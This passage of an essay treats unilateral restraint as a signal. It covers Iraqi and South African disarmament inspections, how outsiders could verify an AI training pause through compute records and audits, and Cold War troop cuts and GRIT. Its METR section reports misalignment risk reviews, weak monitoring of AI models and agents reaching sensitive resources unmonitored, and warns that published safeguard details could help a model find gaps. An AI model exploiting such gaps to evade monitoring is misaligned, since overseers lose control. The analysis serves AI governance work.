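The American government also had what looked like direct evidence from a source known as Curveball, who had described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. His story was false, as Aftergood (2006) notes in an account of questions that Leitenberg raised. American contractors nevertheless built some kind of replica of the design and reportedly found that it worked. This showed that such a laboratory was possible, but it did not show that Iraq had one.

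The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 and invaded it in March 2003, after more than a decade of sanctions. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no weapons stockpiles of the kind the two governments had alleged. In 2004 it concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had apparently destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Although the team could go anywhere and question scientists in custody, it reported that it lacked the evidence to document complete destruction of the biological agents.

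### South Africa opens its books, 1993

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons and begun a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1990. Technicians took the weapons apart and melted down the highly enriched uranium, and in July 1991 the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. De Klerk did not tell parliament the full story until 24 March 1993.

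For nearly two years after giving up its nuclear weapons, South Africa did not disclose that it had ever had them, and its disarmament reassured almost nobody. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were already checking its declared uranium. But foreign governments had suspected a weapons programme since 1977, when satellites photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and some suspected that the country was still hiding material.

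After the announcement, the IAEA added weapons specialists to its team, and South Africa let them visit sites they asked to see and interview people who had worked on the programme. The government had shredded the weapon designs but kept the uranium enrichment plant's daily operating records. In *Nuclear Verification in South Africa* (1995), the IAEA inspectors Adolf von Baeckmann, Gary Dillon and Demetrius Perricos explained that they used such records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. The estimate was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. Inspectors also watched workers make the Kalahari test shafts unusable.

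Observers never agreed about the motive. De Klerk said that the threat had receded as Cuban troops left Angola and the Cold War ended, and that the weapons had become an obstacle to good relations with other countries. Others suspected that the white government did not want to leave a bomb to the Black majority that was about to elect its successor. The inspectors did not have to settle the question, because either motive was consistent with the weapons being gone. Other governments accepted the result. South Africa helped negotiate the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, and the following year African states signed a treaty making the continent a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

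Unlike Iraq, South Africa had no rival with a strong interest in disbelieving it, and it had not spent years lying to inspectors. The material also mattered. Enriched uranium is scarce and slow to make, and inspectors can weigh it. A biological programme can regrow its stock from a small vial, so accounting for 99% of the stock gives inspectors little assurance.

### What an outsider would need to see of a training pause

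A training pause is harder to verify than limits on uranium but easier to verify than a ban on anthrax. AI chips are expensive, countable and hard to hide in large numbers, but the same chips can both train models and answer customers' questions, so an outsider would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

| Evidence | Who has it in 2026 | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
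| Records of computing jobs | The developer, and in part the cloud companies that rent it chips | Jobs that the developer mislabels or leaves out; chips it rents elsewhere |
| Power use | Data centre operators and utilities; outsiders can make rough estimates from satellite images and permits | A switch between training and serving customers |
| Accounts from staff | Journalists and officials, when employees choose to talk | Work that few employees know about |
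| Independent auditors | Reviewers whom the developer invites, such as METR | Whatever the developer doesn't show them |
| Monitoring devices on the chips | Mostly researchers' designs and prototypes | Chips without a device; successful tampering |

Power use seems like the easiest thing for outsiders to check, and it might reveal some kinds of training. Thousands of chips training one model work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, while customer demand follows people's waking hours. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI stopped in August, is harder to detect because a model attempting tasks uses chips in much the same way as one answering customers. A company short of computing capacity, as OpenAI was in September, would also probably use the idle chips to serve customers, so its power use might hardly change during a genuine pause.

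Computing records would allow a calculation closer to the South African one. Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips and pauses for 11 days. The chips can supply 52.8 million chip-hours in that time, and an auditor can try to match all of them to permitted work. If the auditor can account for 95%, the rest is equivalent to 10,000 chips running continuously. That is too little for the largest training run but enough for a good deal of secret research. The auditor would also need to know about every chip, including any the developer rents from companies unknown to the auditor.

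Researchers have suggested ways to make the records harder to falsify. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and an inspector could repeat parts of it to check that they produce the snapshots. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them and whistleblower programmes. They think states could eventually combine these to check rules on large-scale AI development. But they found that most of the technology had yet to be built or tested against someone trying to defeat it, so a developer that paused in the autumn of 2026 could not have used it.

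Even perfect records would not settle what counts as stopping. While its largest planned training run was on hold in August, OpenAI continued smaller runs to study how its models behaved. An outsider who detected training would therefore not have proved that the company had lied. A developer that wants others to verify its pause would have to state before it begins which models, which kinds of training and how much computing the pause covers, so that auditors have something to check against.

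### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest thing to outside inspection in 2026 is METR's work inside AI companies. METR examines claims that a developer's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it depends on the company for much of the evidence. Like a claim to have stopped training, which METR does not check, these are claims about an absence.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR used public evidence, its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete, and unpublished material, including an unredacted copy of the report. By May, METR (2026) had also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that the original version did not adequately support this conclusion, then published an updated review that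 took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. Although METR can only publish its opinion, it had apparently influenced what Anthropic would tell the public.

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August and ran to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists unflattering disclosures that Anthropic had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that it had once let unrestricted agents reach sensitive resources without monitoring. Admissions like these make a company easier to believe, as long as it has not left out something worse, but people who had only the public version could not tell whether it had.

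On 20 October 2026, METR published its review of the part of the report that covers misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. METR had seen examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

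The withheld material counted against the company. Even a careful reader of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. METR's review corrected that impression without publishing the examples, as an auditor with privileged access is meant to do.

METR could not establish that the models were safe for the reasons Anthropic gave. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. The search was not very likely to find a problem, so finding none should not change an observer's view much.

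A reviewer of a training pause would have more concrete evidence than METR had about a model's aims, because computing jobs leave records. But the reviewer would face the same limit on access. METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it, and no known law required Anthropic to show more.

### What inspection gives away

Openness carries risks, so a sincere developer may reasonably refuse to be fully open. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states seldom agree to limit arms because the monitoring that would prove compliance also exposes them to attack. In one of their cases, Iraq's government feared that inspectors would pass on what they saw to its enemies. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN inspections to spy on Iraq.

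A competitor with a complete log of a developer's computing jobs would learn which experiments the developer thought worth running, how large they were and which ones it abandoned. One careless auditor could leak what the developer learned from years of expensive trial and error. Security is a more serious worry. An outsider would have to examine OpenAI's new safeguards to judge whether it was right to restart training after its September pause. But a detailed public description of those safeguards would also help an attacker, or a model trained on the description, find gaps in them.

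Developers can reduce this conflict by letting a few people see everything and publish only their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement from METR that the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement reveals no secrets but lets readers know whether, in METR's judgment, the missing material mattered. A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of each day's computing log during a pause, as Anthropic did with its descriptions of unfixed software flaws. An auditor could then detect later changes to the log, but not jobs the developer had left out from the start.

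A developer can also give up the means to continue, which leaves less to inspect. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes it difficult or impossible for a state to do what it has promised not to do. A developer might lease its main training cluster to another company for the length of a pause. The tenant would know whether it had the chips, and would complain loudly if it didn't. The developer would not have to show anyone its research. It could still train on chips it had elsewhere, but it would have fewer.

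These arrangements all depend on an intermediary that the doubtful observer trusts. An American regulator might accept METR's word about an American company, but a Chinese laboratory has little reason to, since METR is American and works with the companies' permission. AI developers have no equivalent of the IAEA to invite. South Africa could satisfy many governments at once by inviting the agency because it answered to all of them and employed inspectors from many countries.

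## Why distrustful observers see a trick or weakness

Even an inspector whom everyone trusts can confirm only that a developer has stopped training, not why. Observers have to infer the motive themselves, and their inferences depend heavily on what they already thought of the developer.

### One pause, two observers

The observer in the earlier example was fairly open-minded and gave sincerity a prior probability of 0.30. A distrustful observer, perhaps an official in a rival capital, might instead start with a probability of 0.05 that the developer is sincere, 0.35 that it is weak and 0.60 that it is strategic. The two observers agree about how likely each type of developer is to pause.

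| Step | Sincere | Weak | Strategic | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the pause | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Chance that this type would pause | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Multiply the two | 0.030 | 0.105 | 0.060 | 0.195 |
| Divide by 0.195 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The pause triples the distrustful observer's belief in sincerity, but weakness becomes the leading explanation. The same pause hardly changed the open-minded observer's belief in weakness, because the two observers had different expectations. The distrustful observer gave a pause a probability of only 0.195. A weak developer would pause with a probability of 0.30, which is higher, so this observer takes the pause as evidence of weakness.

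Suppose the developer now proves that it had plenty of idle chips, and that this proof would be available with probability 0.8 if the developer is sincere or strategic, and 0.2 if it is weak. The distrustful observer's beliefs become 0.26 for sincerity, 0.23 for weakness and 0.52 for strategy. The evidence against weakness has mainly increased this observer's belief that the restraint is strategic.

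A low prior slows learning but doesn't prevent it. If the developer paused a second time, for reasons unconnected with the first pause, the observer who had heard nothing about the chips would put the probability that the developer is sincere at 0.32. After a third such pause, the observer would put it at 0.52.

Two kinds of observer would never be convinced that the developer is sincere. One gives sincerity a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Yoder accordingly lists uncertainty about the sender's goals among the necessary conditions for reassurance. The other adjusts the second row of the table to suit the conclusion, deciding after each pause that a weak developer would have been just as likely to pause as a sincere one. The odds of sincerity against weakness then stay at one to seven, and no number of pauses can raise the probability of sincerity above 0.125. Political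 scientists call this sort of belief inherent bad faith. Someone who holds it assumes that the opponent is hostile by nature and behaves well only when it is forced to or is planning something.

### How Dulles saw the Soviet Union

*The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962), the classic study of inherent bad faith, is about John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Holsti assumed that leaders act on their image of a situation rather than on the situation itself. He used "belief system" for a person's complete view of the world and "image" for one part of it, such as their view of a rival state.

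To measure Dulles's image of the Soviet Union, Holsti went through 434 of his public documents, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress. He broke the relevant sentences into 3,584 simple judgements of the Soviet Union and scored each for direction and strength on one of four scales: whether Soviet policy was friendly or hostile, whether the country was strong or weak, whether it was succeeding or failing, and whether it was good or bad in general. He then averaged the scores for each period to see which scales moved together.

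When Dulles described Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to describe the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful. Over half-year periods, both correlations were a little above 0.7. His general opinion of the country had almost no correlation with how hostile he thought its policy was. Dulles could see that Soviet conduct had improved, but he attributed the improvement to failure and frustration and did not think better of the country's character because of it.

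The correlation rests on only about a dozen half-year periods over six years, which is a small sample. Dulles was also speaking in public, where he needed to hold allies together and persuade Congress to fund defence, so he had reason to play down good news from Moscow. And a correlation can't show that he was wrong, since a state may really become more accommodating as it gets into difficulty.

### Khrushchev's troop cuts

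Private records resolve some of these doubts. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) uses minutes of the National Security Council and other archives to reconstruct how American leaders judged Soviet gestures, including four large unilateral cuts to the Soviet armed forces under Nikita Khrushchev.

| Announced | Size of the cut | How officials in Washington explained it |
|---|---|---|
| August 1955 | 640,000 | Perhaps only a corrected figure, since Moscow published no totals |
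| May 1956 | 1.2 million | A need for workers; an attempt to undermine West German rearmament; a copy of earlier American cuts |
| January 1958 | 300,000 | An attempt to calm the West after Soviet technical successes |
| January 1960 | 1.2 million, including 250,000 officers | Reliance on missiles, and a decision to compete without general war |

The Soviet troop cut of 1956 should have been an effective signal. American commanders believed that the Soviet Union had 175 combat-ready divisions and that only nuclear weapons kept them out of Western Europe. By cutting troops, Moscow was giving up part of its greatest advantage. TIME's *Foreign News* reported that the cut meant disbanding 63 divisions and brigades, and described the Western response as "confused, contradictory and uncertain".

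Dulles told the National Security Council that the Soviet Union needed the demobilised men in industry and above all in farming. He also thought Moscow was trying to encourage neutralism in West Germany. A year later he told American ambassadors that manpower was "the most meaningless thing to talk about", because trained reservists could quickly return to the ranks. A newspaper quoted by Taiwan Today also said Moscow was demobilising for efficiency, because Soviet farms and heavy industry needed so many workers.

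President Dwight Eisenhower thought the Soviets were merely copying his own policy of relying on nuclear weapons and a smaller army. In May 1955, US intelligence analysts had forecast that Soviet forces would stay about the same size and become more effective. They were wrong about the size by more than a million men. In August 1956 they still expected Soviet forces to become more effective, but now because the forces were adapting to nuclear war.

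Dulles had some grounds for this interpretation, even though it looks like inherent bad faith. He had said in November 1955 that defence spending was too heavy a burden for the Soviet Union and that it might cut its forces even without an agreement. It did so six months later, which gave his explanation some support. The Americans also couldn't tell how big the cut was. Moscow later implied that it had 5.76 million men under arms in 1955, but Soviet documents opened decades afterwards put the authorised strength at 4.8 million. The Soviet Union had made some of the reduction quietly after Stalin's death in 1953, when it could not reassure anybody.

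Washington also explained the smaller cut of 1958 as a tactic. The U.S. Department of State told its mission to NATO that Moscow evidently hoped to slow Western rearmament by calming the fears its technological boasts had raised. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a few months earlier.

### What Khrushchev told his colleagues

Historians can now compare these explanations with what Khrushchev wrote in private. *Copy of a Note from N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC* (1959) is his memorandum to the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, proposing the last and boldest troop cut. He wanted to release between 1 and 1.5 million men, whether or not other countries did the same.

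Khrushchev's first argument for the cut was that nuclear missiles could deter an attack and the Soviet Union did not intend to attack anyone, so it was irrational to keep paying for an enormous army as well. Someone sincerely practicing restraint would say something similar. But he also expected the cut to free money for the economy, as Dulles had always suspected, and to bring the Soviet Union great prestige. He thought it would be even better if the West refused to follow, because its armies would "suck at budgets" while the Soviet economy grew.

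Khrushchev confirmed the worry about reservists. He suggested replacing part of the standing army with a civilian militia, storing weapons near the members' homes, and flying whole divisions to Germany within days if necessary. He proposed spreading the cut over up to two years so that he could see how things developed.

He also wrote that the size of the Soviet army frightened even honest people in the West who wanted disarmament, because they suspected that Soviet proposals "might be a tactical move". He thought a real reduction would strengthen these people and weaken the militarists who pointed to Soviet might. He was trying to overcome the distrust that this literature describes, and he expected to benefit from doing so.

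All three readings were therefore partly right. Dulles was right that economic need played a part, but wrong to treat it as proof that the Soviets did not want better relations. Bowen cites the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's finding that labour shortages were not severe enough to force the cuts, and that Khrushchev had politically safer ways to deal with them. A government under economic strain can still choose what to cut, and the Soviet government chose to cut what its rival feared most.

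American officials read the 1960 cut more accurately. Allen Dulles, the CIA director and the late secretary's brother, largely accepted Khrushchev's figures and told the National Security Council that the speech seemed to rule out general war as a deliberate Soviet policy. Bowen argues that leaders believe a reassuring signal when they can see the sender risking his own position at home. By dismissing 250,000 officers, Khrushchev was openly challenging the army that had helped save him from a coup in 1957, whereas the Americans had thought the 1956 cut would make his position safer.

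This account is plausible, but too much changed between the two cases for them to prove it. The second cut was easier to verify. It left the Soviet Union with fewer soldiers than Eisenhower's adviser considered safe for the United States, so nobody could call it catching up. John Foster Dulles had also died in 1959, so we cannot know how he would have interpreted the second cut.

Khrushchev was understood, but that didn't lead the United States to match his cut either. The American discussion soon returned to missiles and inspection, and Defence Secretary Thomas Gates saw no fundamental change in the threat to Berlin. On 8 July 1961 Khrushchev suspended the reductions, saying that the Western military build-up over Berlin had compelled him to, according to Real Time 1960s' *Tough talk from Khrushchev*. Americans who had refused to match the cut could feel vindicated, although their refusal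 may have helped cause the reversal.

### Whether a fixed belief can move

Ullrich (2014), in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation and Leadership Change in the Soviet Union, 1953-56*, challenges the idea that distrustful observers never change their minds. He agrees that the belief that Soviet leaders were still Stalinists acted as a mental "dam" against signs of change until 1956. But he argues that Dulles and Eisenhower had both changed their view by the end of that year. The Communist Party's congress in February 1956, where Khrushchev denounced Stalin in a secret speech, weakened that belief.

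Bowen shows a less flexible Dulles. In June 1956, after reading the speech, Dulles called Khrushchev the most dangerous Soviet leader since the revolution, and he took the upheaval as more evidence of Soviet weakness. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a person can stop believing that a rival's leaders are Stalinists and still see them as opponents. Dulles told the National Security Council in March 1958 that Soviet intentions were doubtless still bad but that "their behavior, at least, was better".

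If Ullrich is right, Dulles and Eisenhower learned more from Khrushchev's closed-door speech to his own party than from his publicly announced discharge of more than a million soldiers. This makes sense because the speech endangered Khrushchev at home and he had not written it to impress Americans, so they had less reason to discount it.

### Who makes the offer

A single statesman may be unusual, and historians can't rerun 1956 with a different sender, but psychologists can vary the sender in small experiments. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger's *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991) describes a study in which researchers asked pedestrians in California for their opinion of a nuclear disarmament plan. Under the plan, the two superpowers would immediately halve their long-range weapons and then reduce them further over the following years. Everyone heard the same plan, but the researchers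 credited it to President Ronald Reagan, to a group of unnamed analysts, or to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

When people thought the plan was Reagan's, 90% considered it either good for the United States or even-handed. That fell to 80% when they thought it came from the analysts and 44% when they thought it came from Gorbachev. Ross and Stillinger called this reactive devaluation, meaning that people value an offer less because an opponent made it.

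A second study found that students valued a concession less when they believed they were about to get it. It used a real dispute at Stanford, where students wanted the university to sell its investments in companies operating in apartheid South Africa. The researchers described two compromises. The university would either sell its shares in certain companies immediately or set a deadline for selling everything if apartheid had not been dismantled. Among students who believed the university was about to adopt the deadline, 85% rated the immediate sale as the bigger concession, compared with 40% of those who believed it was about to adopt the immediate sale and 69% of those who heard of no imminent decision.

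Neither result proves that people were irrational. Gorbachev was unlikely to propose a plan he expected to hurt the Soviet Union, so his name was relevant information. The students could also have reasoned that the university would pick whatever cost it least. But the pedestrians were given the terms, and changing the name still moved opinion by 46 percentage points. That seems too large a shift for people who could judge the plan on its merits, though perhaps few felt able to.

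Researchers later found the same effect in a far more bitter conflict. Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward, Michael Katz and Ross reported in 2002 that Jewish Israelis rated an actual peace proposal from their own government lower when they believed the Palestinians had written it.

All of these were offers, which require little sacrifice. Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun tested costly signals in *The Price of Peace* (2020), using two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme. The people who needed reassurance least updated their beliefs most, so costly signals drove opinion further apart. Standard signalling theory implies the reverse, that a larger sacrifice by Iran should reassure suspicious Americans most because they have the most to learn. But hawks, who tend to see the world as dangerous and favour force, could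 decide that Iran had given up little of value.

In the worked example, both observers agreed on how much the pause cost and what each type would do. The Iran experiments suggest that people disagree on these points too, and that a sender can't calculate the strength of its signal from its own losses. For example, a rival may think a developer lost nothing by pausing when it lost $200 million.

Researchers disagree about how often distrustful people dismiss evidence. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) pools many experiments in which Americans read arguments and facts about political issues. People on opposite sides usually moved in the same direction by similar amounts, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Most of the experiments concerned domestic policy, and a sceptic has more room to explain away evidence about a foreign enemy's motives. Still, the results are a good reason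 not to assume that evidence has no effect on distrustful people. They may change their views as much as anyone else but remain distrustful because they started with much less trust.

### When a hawk makes peace

People also judge restraint by whether it fits the sender's record. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks examined the saying that only Nixon, a famous anti-communist, could have gone to China. They ran survey experiments in which Americans read about a president in a dispute with a foreign rival. They varied whether he had a hawkish or dovish reputation, whether he chose conciliation, and whether it worked.

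Conciliation hurt hawks less politically than it hurt doves. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk chose it, presumably because a hawk would not have done so without good cause. They also came to see a hawk who made peace as a moderate, but saw a dove who did the same as following an ideology. Hawks kept their advantage even when conciliation failed.

These respondents were judging their own leader. Foreigners have to decide whether they can trust the other side, and a hawkish past could count against the leader making the overture. Mattes and Weeks studied foreign overtures in *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (2022) and did not find the same advantage for hawks abroad. A reputation for toughness may therefore help a leader win support for restraint at home while making it harder to convince the rival.

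### Whether restraint earns a reputation for weakness

Critics of unilateral restraint usually fear that, in the longer term, a rival who sees one concession will expect more and start to push for them. They often cite two decisions by President Jimmy Carter as examples.

On 30 June 1977, President Jimmy Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber, which would have cost roughly $100 million per plane. He preferred to arm the older B-52s with cruise missiles, which could be launched from outside Soviet air defences. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. Robert Dornan, a Republican congressman, said, "They're breaking out the vodka and caviar in Moscow."

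Soviet commentators complained about the cruise missiles. In Bowen's account of the arms talks that September, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered to compromise on land-based missiles with several warheads if the United States would count bombers carrying cruise missiles under a joint limit. He also brought assurances about the range of a Soviet bomber, the Backfire. Moscow had seen that Carter was replacing one weapon with another and bargained over the replacement. It gave him no visible credit for the cancellation, but there is also little sign that it concluded he would give way on other things, and it made concessions of its own that month.

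The second decision was closer to a deliberate signal. In April 1978 Carter deferred production of the neutron bomb, a warhead designed to kill tank crews with radiation while causing less blast damage, and said his final decision would depend on Soviet restraint. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was not impressed, but he said later that month that his country would not produce neutron weapons unless the United States did. Carter dismissed this pledge as insignificant because the weapon was meant to stop massed Soviet tanks, so Moscow had no use for it.

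On 8 June 1978, two months after the deferral, Brezhnev told the Politburo that relations had deteriorated, mainly because Carter's foreign policy was becoming more aggressive. Carter had given a harsh speech about the Soviet Union the day before. If the deferral had made Carter look weak, one would expect Soviet leaders to have said so among themselves. Meanwhile, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was treating Soviet concessions in the arms talks much as Dulles had treated the troop cuts, and members of the administration speculated that economic trouble had left Moscow desperate for an agreement.

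Carter's critics connect his restraint with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Soviet records released in the 1990s offer little support for this link. The leadership feared that Afghanistan's ruler, Hafizullah Amin, would turn to the West. It also believed it had little left to lose in its relations with Washington, since NATO had just decided to station new missiles in Europe and the Senate seemed unlikely to approve the arms treaty. But these are only a few documents from a large government, and a low opinion of Carter could have made the risk easier to accept without anyone writing it down. The neutron bomb decision most clearly hurt relations with allies. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, had used up political capital defending the weapon and felt abandoned.

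### The dispute among scholars

Political scientists disagree about whether reputations for weakness form at all. From the 1970s onwards, Robert Jervis questioned whether a retreat in one dispute changes what rivals expect in the next. Jonathan Mercer went further in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), which studied crises before the First World War. He argued that people explain an opponent's unwelcome acts by its character and its welcome acts by its circumstances, so they see an opponent that stands firm as aggressive but assume that one that backs down had no choice. If so, an adversary can acquire a reputation for resolve but hardly ever one for lacking it.

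Mercer's argument also implies that restraint may not reassure a rival. An opponent who attributes restraint to circumstances will not think the sender cowardly, but will not think it trustworthy either. Dulles interpreted the Soviet troop cuts this way. He attributed them to a weak economy and never supposed that Soviet leaders had lost their nerve.

Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) reached a similar conclusion about resolve by examining what leaders said to each other during crises, including those over Berlin from 1958 to 1961. Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western leaders took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear power grew. Press concluded that leaders judge a threat by the opponent's current power and interests, and pay little attention to whether the opponent has kept its word in the past.

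His critics reasonably reply that both sides have already taken reputations into account by the time a crisis begins, so a historian who looks only at crises will miss the effect of reputation. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo therefore studied which states get challenged in the first place, and found that those that had recently backed down were more likely to face new challenges. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Yarhi-Milo asked Americans to compare pairs of imaginary countries. Respondents relied on past behaviour as well as on military power and what was at stake.

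Jervis later moderated his position somewhat. In a 2021 review with Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler, he accepted that reputations matter but stressed that they exist in the minds of particular observers, who notice different events and draw different lessons from them. On present evidence, the claim that backing down in a confrontation never damages a reputation is too strong. But nearly all of this research is about states that gave way under threat. A government that cancels a bomber to save money, or a company that stops a training run of its own accord, has not yielded to anybody. Carter's two decisions are closer to that situation, and there is little sign that they produced the feared reputation.

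### A cautious company and a fast one

Nobody has repeated these experiments with AI developers as the senders, so what follows is inference. A rival laboratory has to judge whether the company that paused is sincere, and then whether the danger it fears is real. A company with a long record of safety warnings, such as Anthropic, might easily convince a rival of its sincerity but not of the danger.

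Suppose an observer gives a 30% chance that some new danger is real. A company known for warnings would pause with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not, because it is easily alarmed. A company known for speed would pause with probability 0.2 if the danger were real and 0.02 if it were not. The observer should raise the chance that the danger is real to 46% if the cautious company pauses and to 81% if the fast one does, which illustrates the hawk's advantage.

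The fast company's advantage depends on its having no other reason to pause. If it would also pause one time in ten because of a failed training run or a shortage of chips, its chances of pausing become 0.3 and 0.12, and the figure falls from 81% to 52%, hardly better than the cautious company's. A fast developer that wants its pause to count as a warning therefore needs above all to show that it didn't pause out of weakness, for instance by letting an auditor confirm that it had working chips and a healthy training run. A cautious developer gains less from such proof, because its critics can still say that it always issues such warnings. It would do better to show them the evidence of danger.

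The cautious company may give observers the clearest information when it keeps training. With the same figures, an observer who learns that it looked at the danger and kept training should lower the estimate from 30% to about 20%, compared with only 26% if the fast company keeps training. A developer that warns about everything can no longer reassure observers in this way, and its warnings also alarm them less.

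Bowen's point about political risk probably applies to companies too. Observers should be more impressed when a chief executive pauses against the wishes of investors than when staff were threatening to leave unless the company paused. If reactive devaluation works among laboratories as it did among pedestrians, a rival will view a proposed pause more favorably when it comes from a neutral scientific body than when it comes from a competitor. To get that more favorable reception, the company that had the idea would have to let someone else take the credit.

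## Small steps that invite a reply

In the worked example, it took three unconnected pauses to raise a distrustful observer's belief in sincerity from 5% to 52%. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed planning a similar series of steps in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side in the Cold War would announce a series of small concessions, carry them out without waiting for a treaty, and invite the other side to match them. He called this graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

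In October 1961, about six weeks after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, Osgood spoke to Tocsin, a student peace group at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he argued that the great powers were geared to respond to each other, so the pattern behind their arms build-up also offered hope of a reduction. Horowitz's *Unilateral Initiatives* quotes Mulford Sibley, who similarly pointed out that each side had armed through its own decisions, without any agreement. Horowitz distinguished unilateral initiatives from unilateral disarmament, in which a country gives up its weapons whatever its rival does. A country using Osgood's method keeps most of its weapons while it waits to see how the rival behaves.

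### The rules and the suspicions they answer

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of Osgood's original rules. Bidgood notes that by 1980 Osgood had ten, with much more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first. Most of the rules make either weakness or strategy a less likely explanation for a step, but some make the other more likely.

The sender announces each step before taking it, says it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites some kind of reply. A rival that simply discovers that a country has fewer soldiers will probably assume it couldn't afford them. An advance announcement is slight evidence against weakness, because a government in trouble often can't choose when to act. But the announcement is also publicity, so it can make the step look more strategic. Osgood wanted the rival to be unable to predict the subject, place or time of a step before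 it was announced. The rival then can't prepare a dismissal or bargain over the step in advance.

The sender then carries out the step on the scheduled date, even if the rival has promised nothing. A government that only wanted a concession would rather get it first. The date also lets the rival check whether the sender did what it said it would.

Wagner writes in *Processes for Impasse Resolution* (1991) that each step should be small enough that the rival can't take advantage of it. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn adds that the step must be large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. Small steps leave the sender visibly able to defend itself, so it does not look weak. But an opportunist can also take small steps without losing much.

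The sender invites a reply without demanding one. If it demanded an equal concession, hardliners on the other side could call compliance a surrender, and a refusal would give the sender a propaganda victory, which is what a strategic sender would want. An open invitation lets the rival respond in another field, with whatever it finds easiest to give. But the sender may then misjudge whether an unrelated friendly gesture was meant as a reply.

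The sender keeps its ability to retaliate throughout. In Wagner's account, if the rival uses force to exploit a step, the sender resists firmly enough to restore the previous position but does not punish the rival for trying. This is the best protection against a reputation for weakness, because the rival can see that the sender's restraint is a choice.

Osgood also wanted variety, with steps in science, culture, trade and law as well as arms, and in different parts of the world. John Foster Dulles attributed Khrushchev's troop cuts to the need for workers on Soviet farms and in factories. He would have found a more varied series harder to explain that way, because a labor shortage gives a government a reason to discharge soldiers but not to welcome its rival's scientists.

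Finally, the sender should continue for a considerable time even without a reply. Burgess and Burgess write that if the other side ignores an initiative, the sender can try a second or even a third time. This rule is in tension with the one about retaliation, since a rival that expects concessions to keep coming has little reason to reciprocate. Osgood addressed this problem by adjusting the risk of each step to the replies received so far. Small steps continue regardless, but the sender takes larger ones only if the rival responds.

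### Whether small steps add up

In Kydd's theory of reassurance, a rival learns nothing from a first step that is too small, because a hostile player would take it too. Osgood relied on many small steps, each perhaps slightly more likely to come from a sincere sender than an insincere one.

Suppose a sincere government is 1.3 times as likely as an insincere one to take each step, and the rival initially sees a 10% chance that the government is sincere. If the steps are independent, ten of them multiply the odds of sincerity by about 13.8 (1.3 to the tenth power), and the rival's estimate rises to about 60%. But the steps in a planned campaign aren't independent, because an opportunist that has decided to stage a peace offensive will take all ten. If only the decision to begin the campaign distinguishes the two types, the estimate rises to just under 13%, however long the campaign lasts.

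Osgood's demand for variety helps here, because each new field may call for a step that an insincere government does not want to take. The steps also have to involve larger sacrifices over time. Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states whom Bidgood cites, objects that nothing in GRIT ensures that actors who were trustworthy over small matters will remain so when the stakes are higher. Each successful round also increases the temptation to cheat. GRIT can therefore build enough trust to start serious talks, but relying on it for the final, largest step would be rash.

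### Why a rival might believe the sender and still not reply

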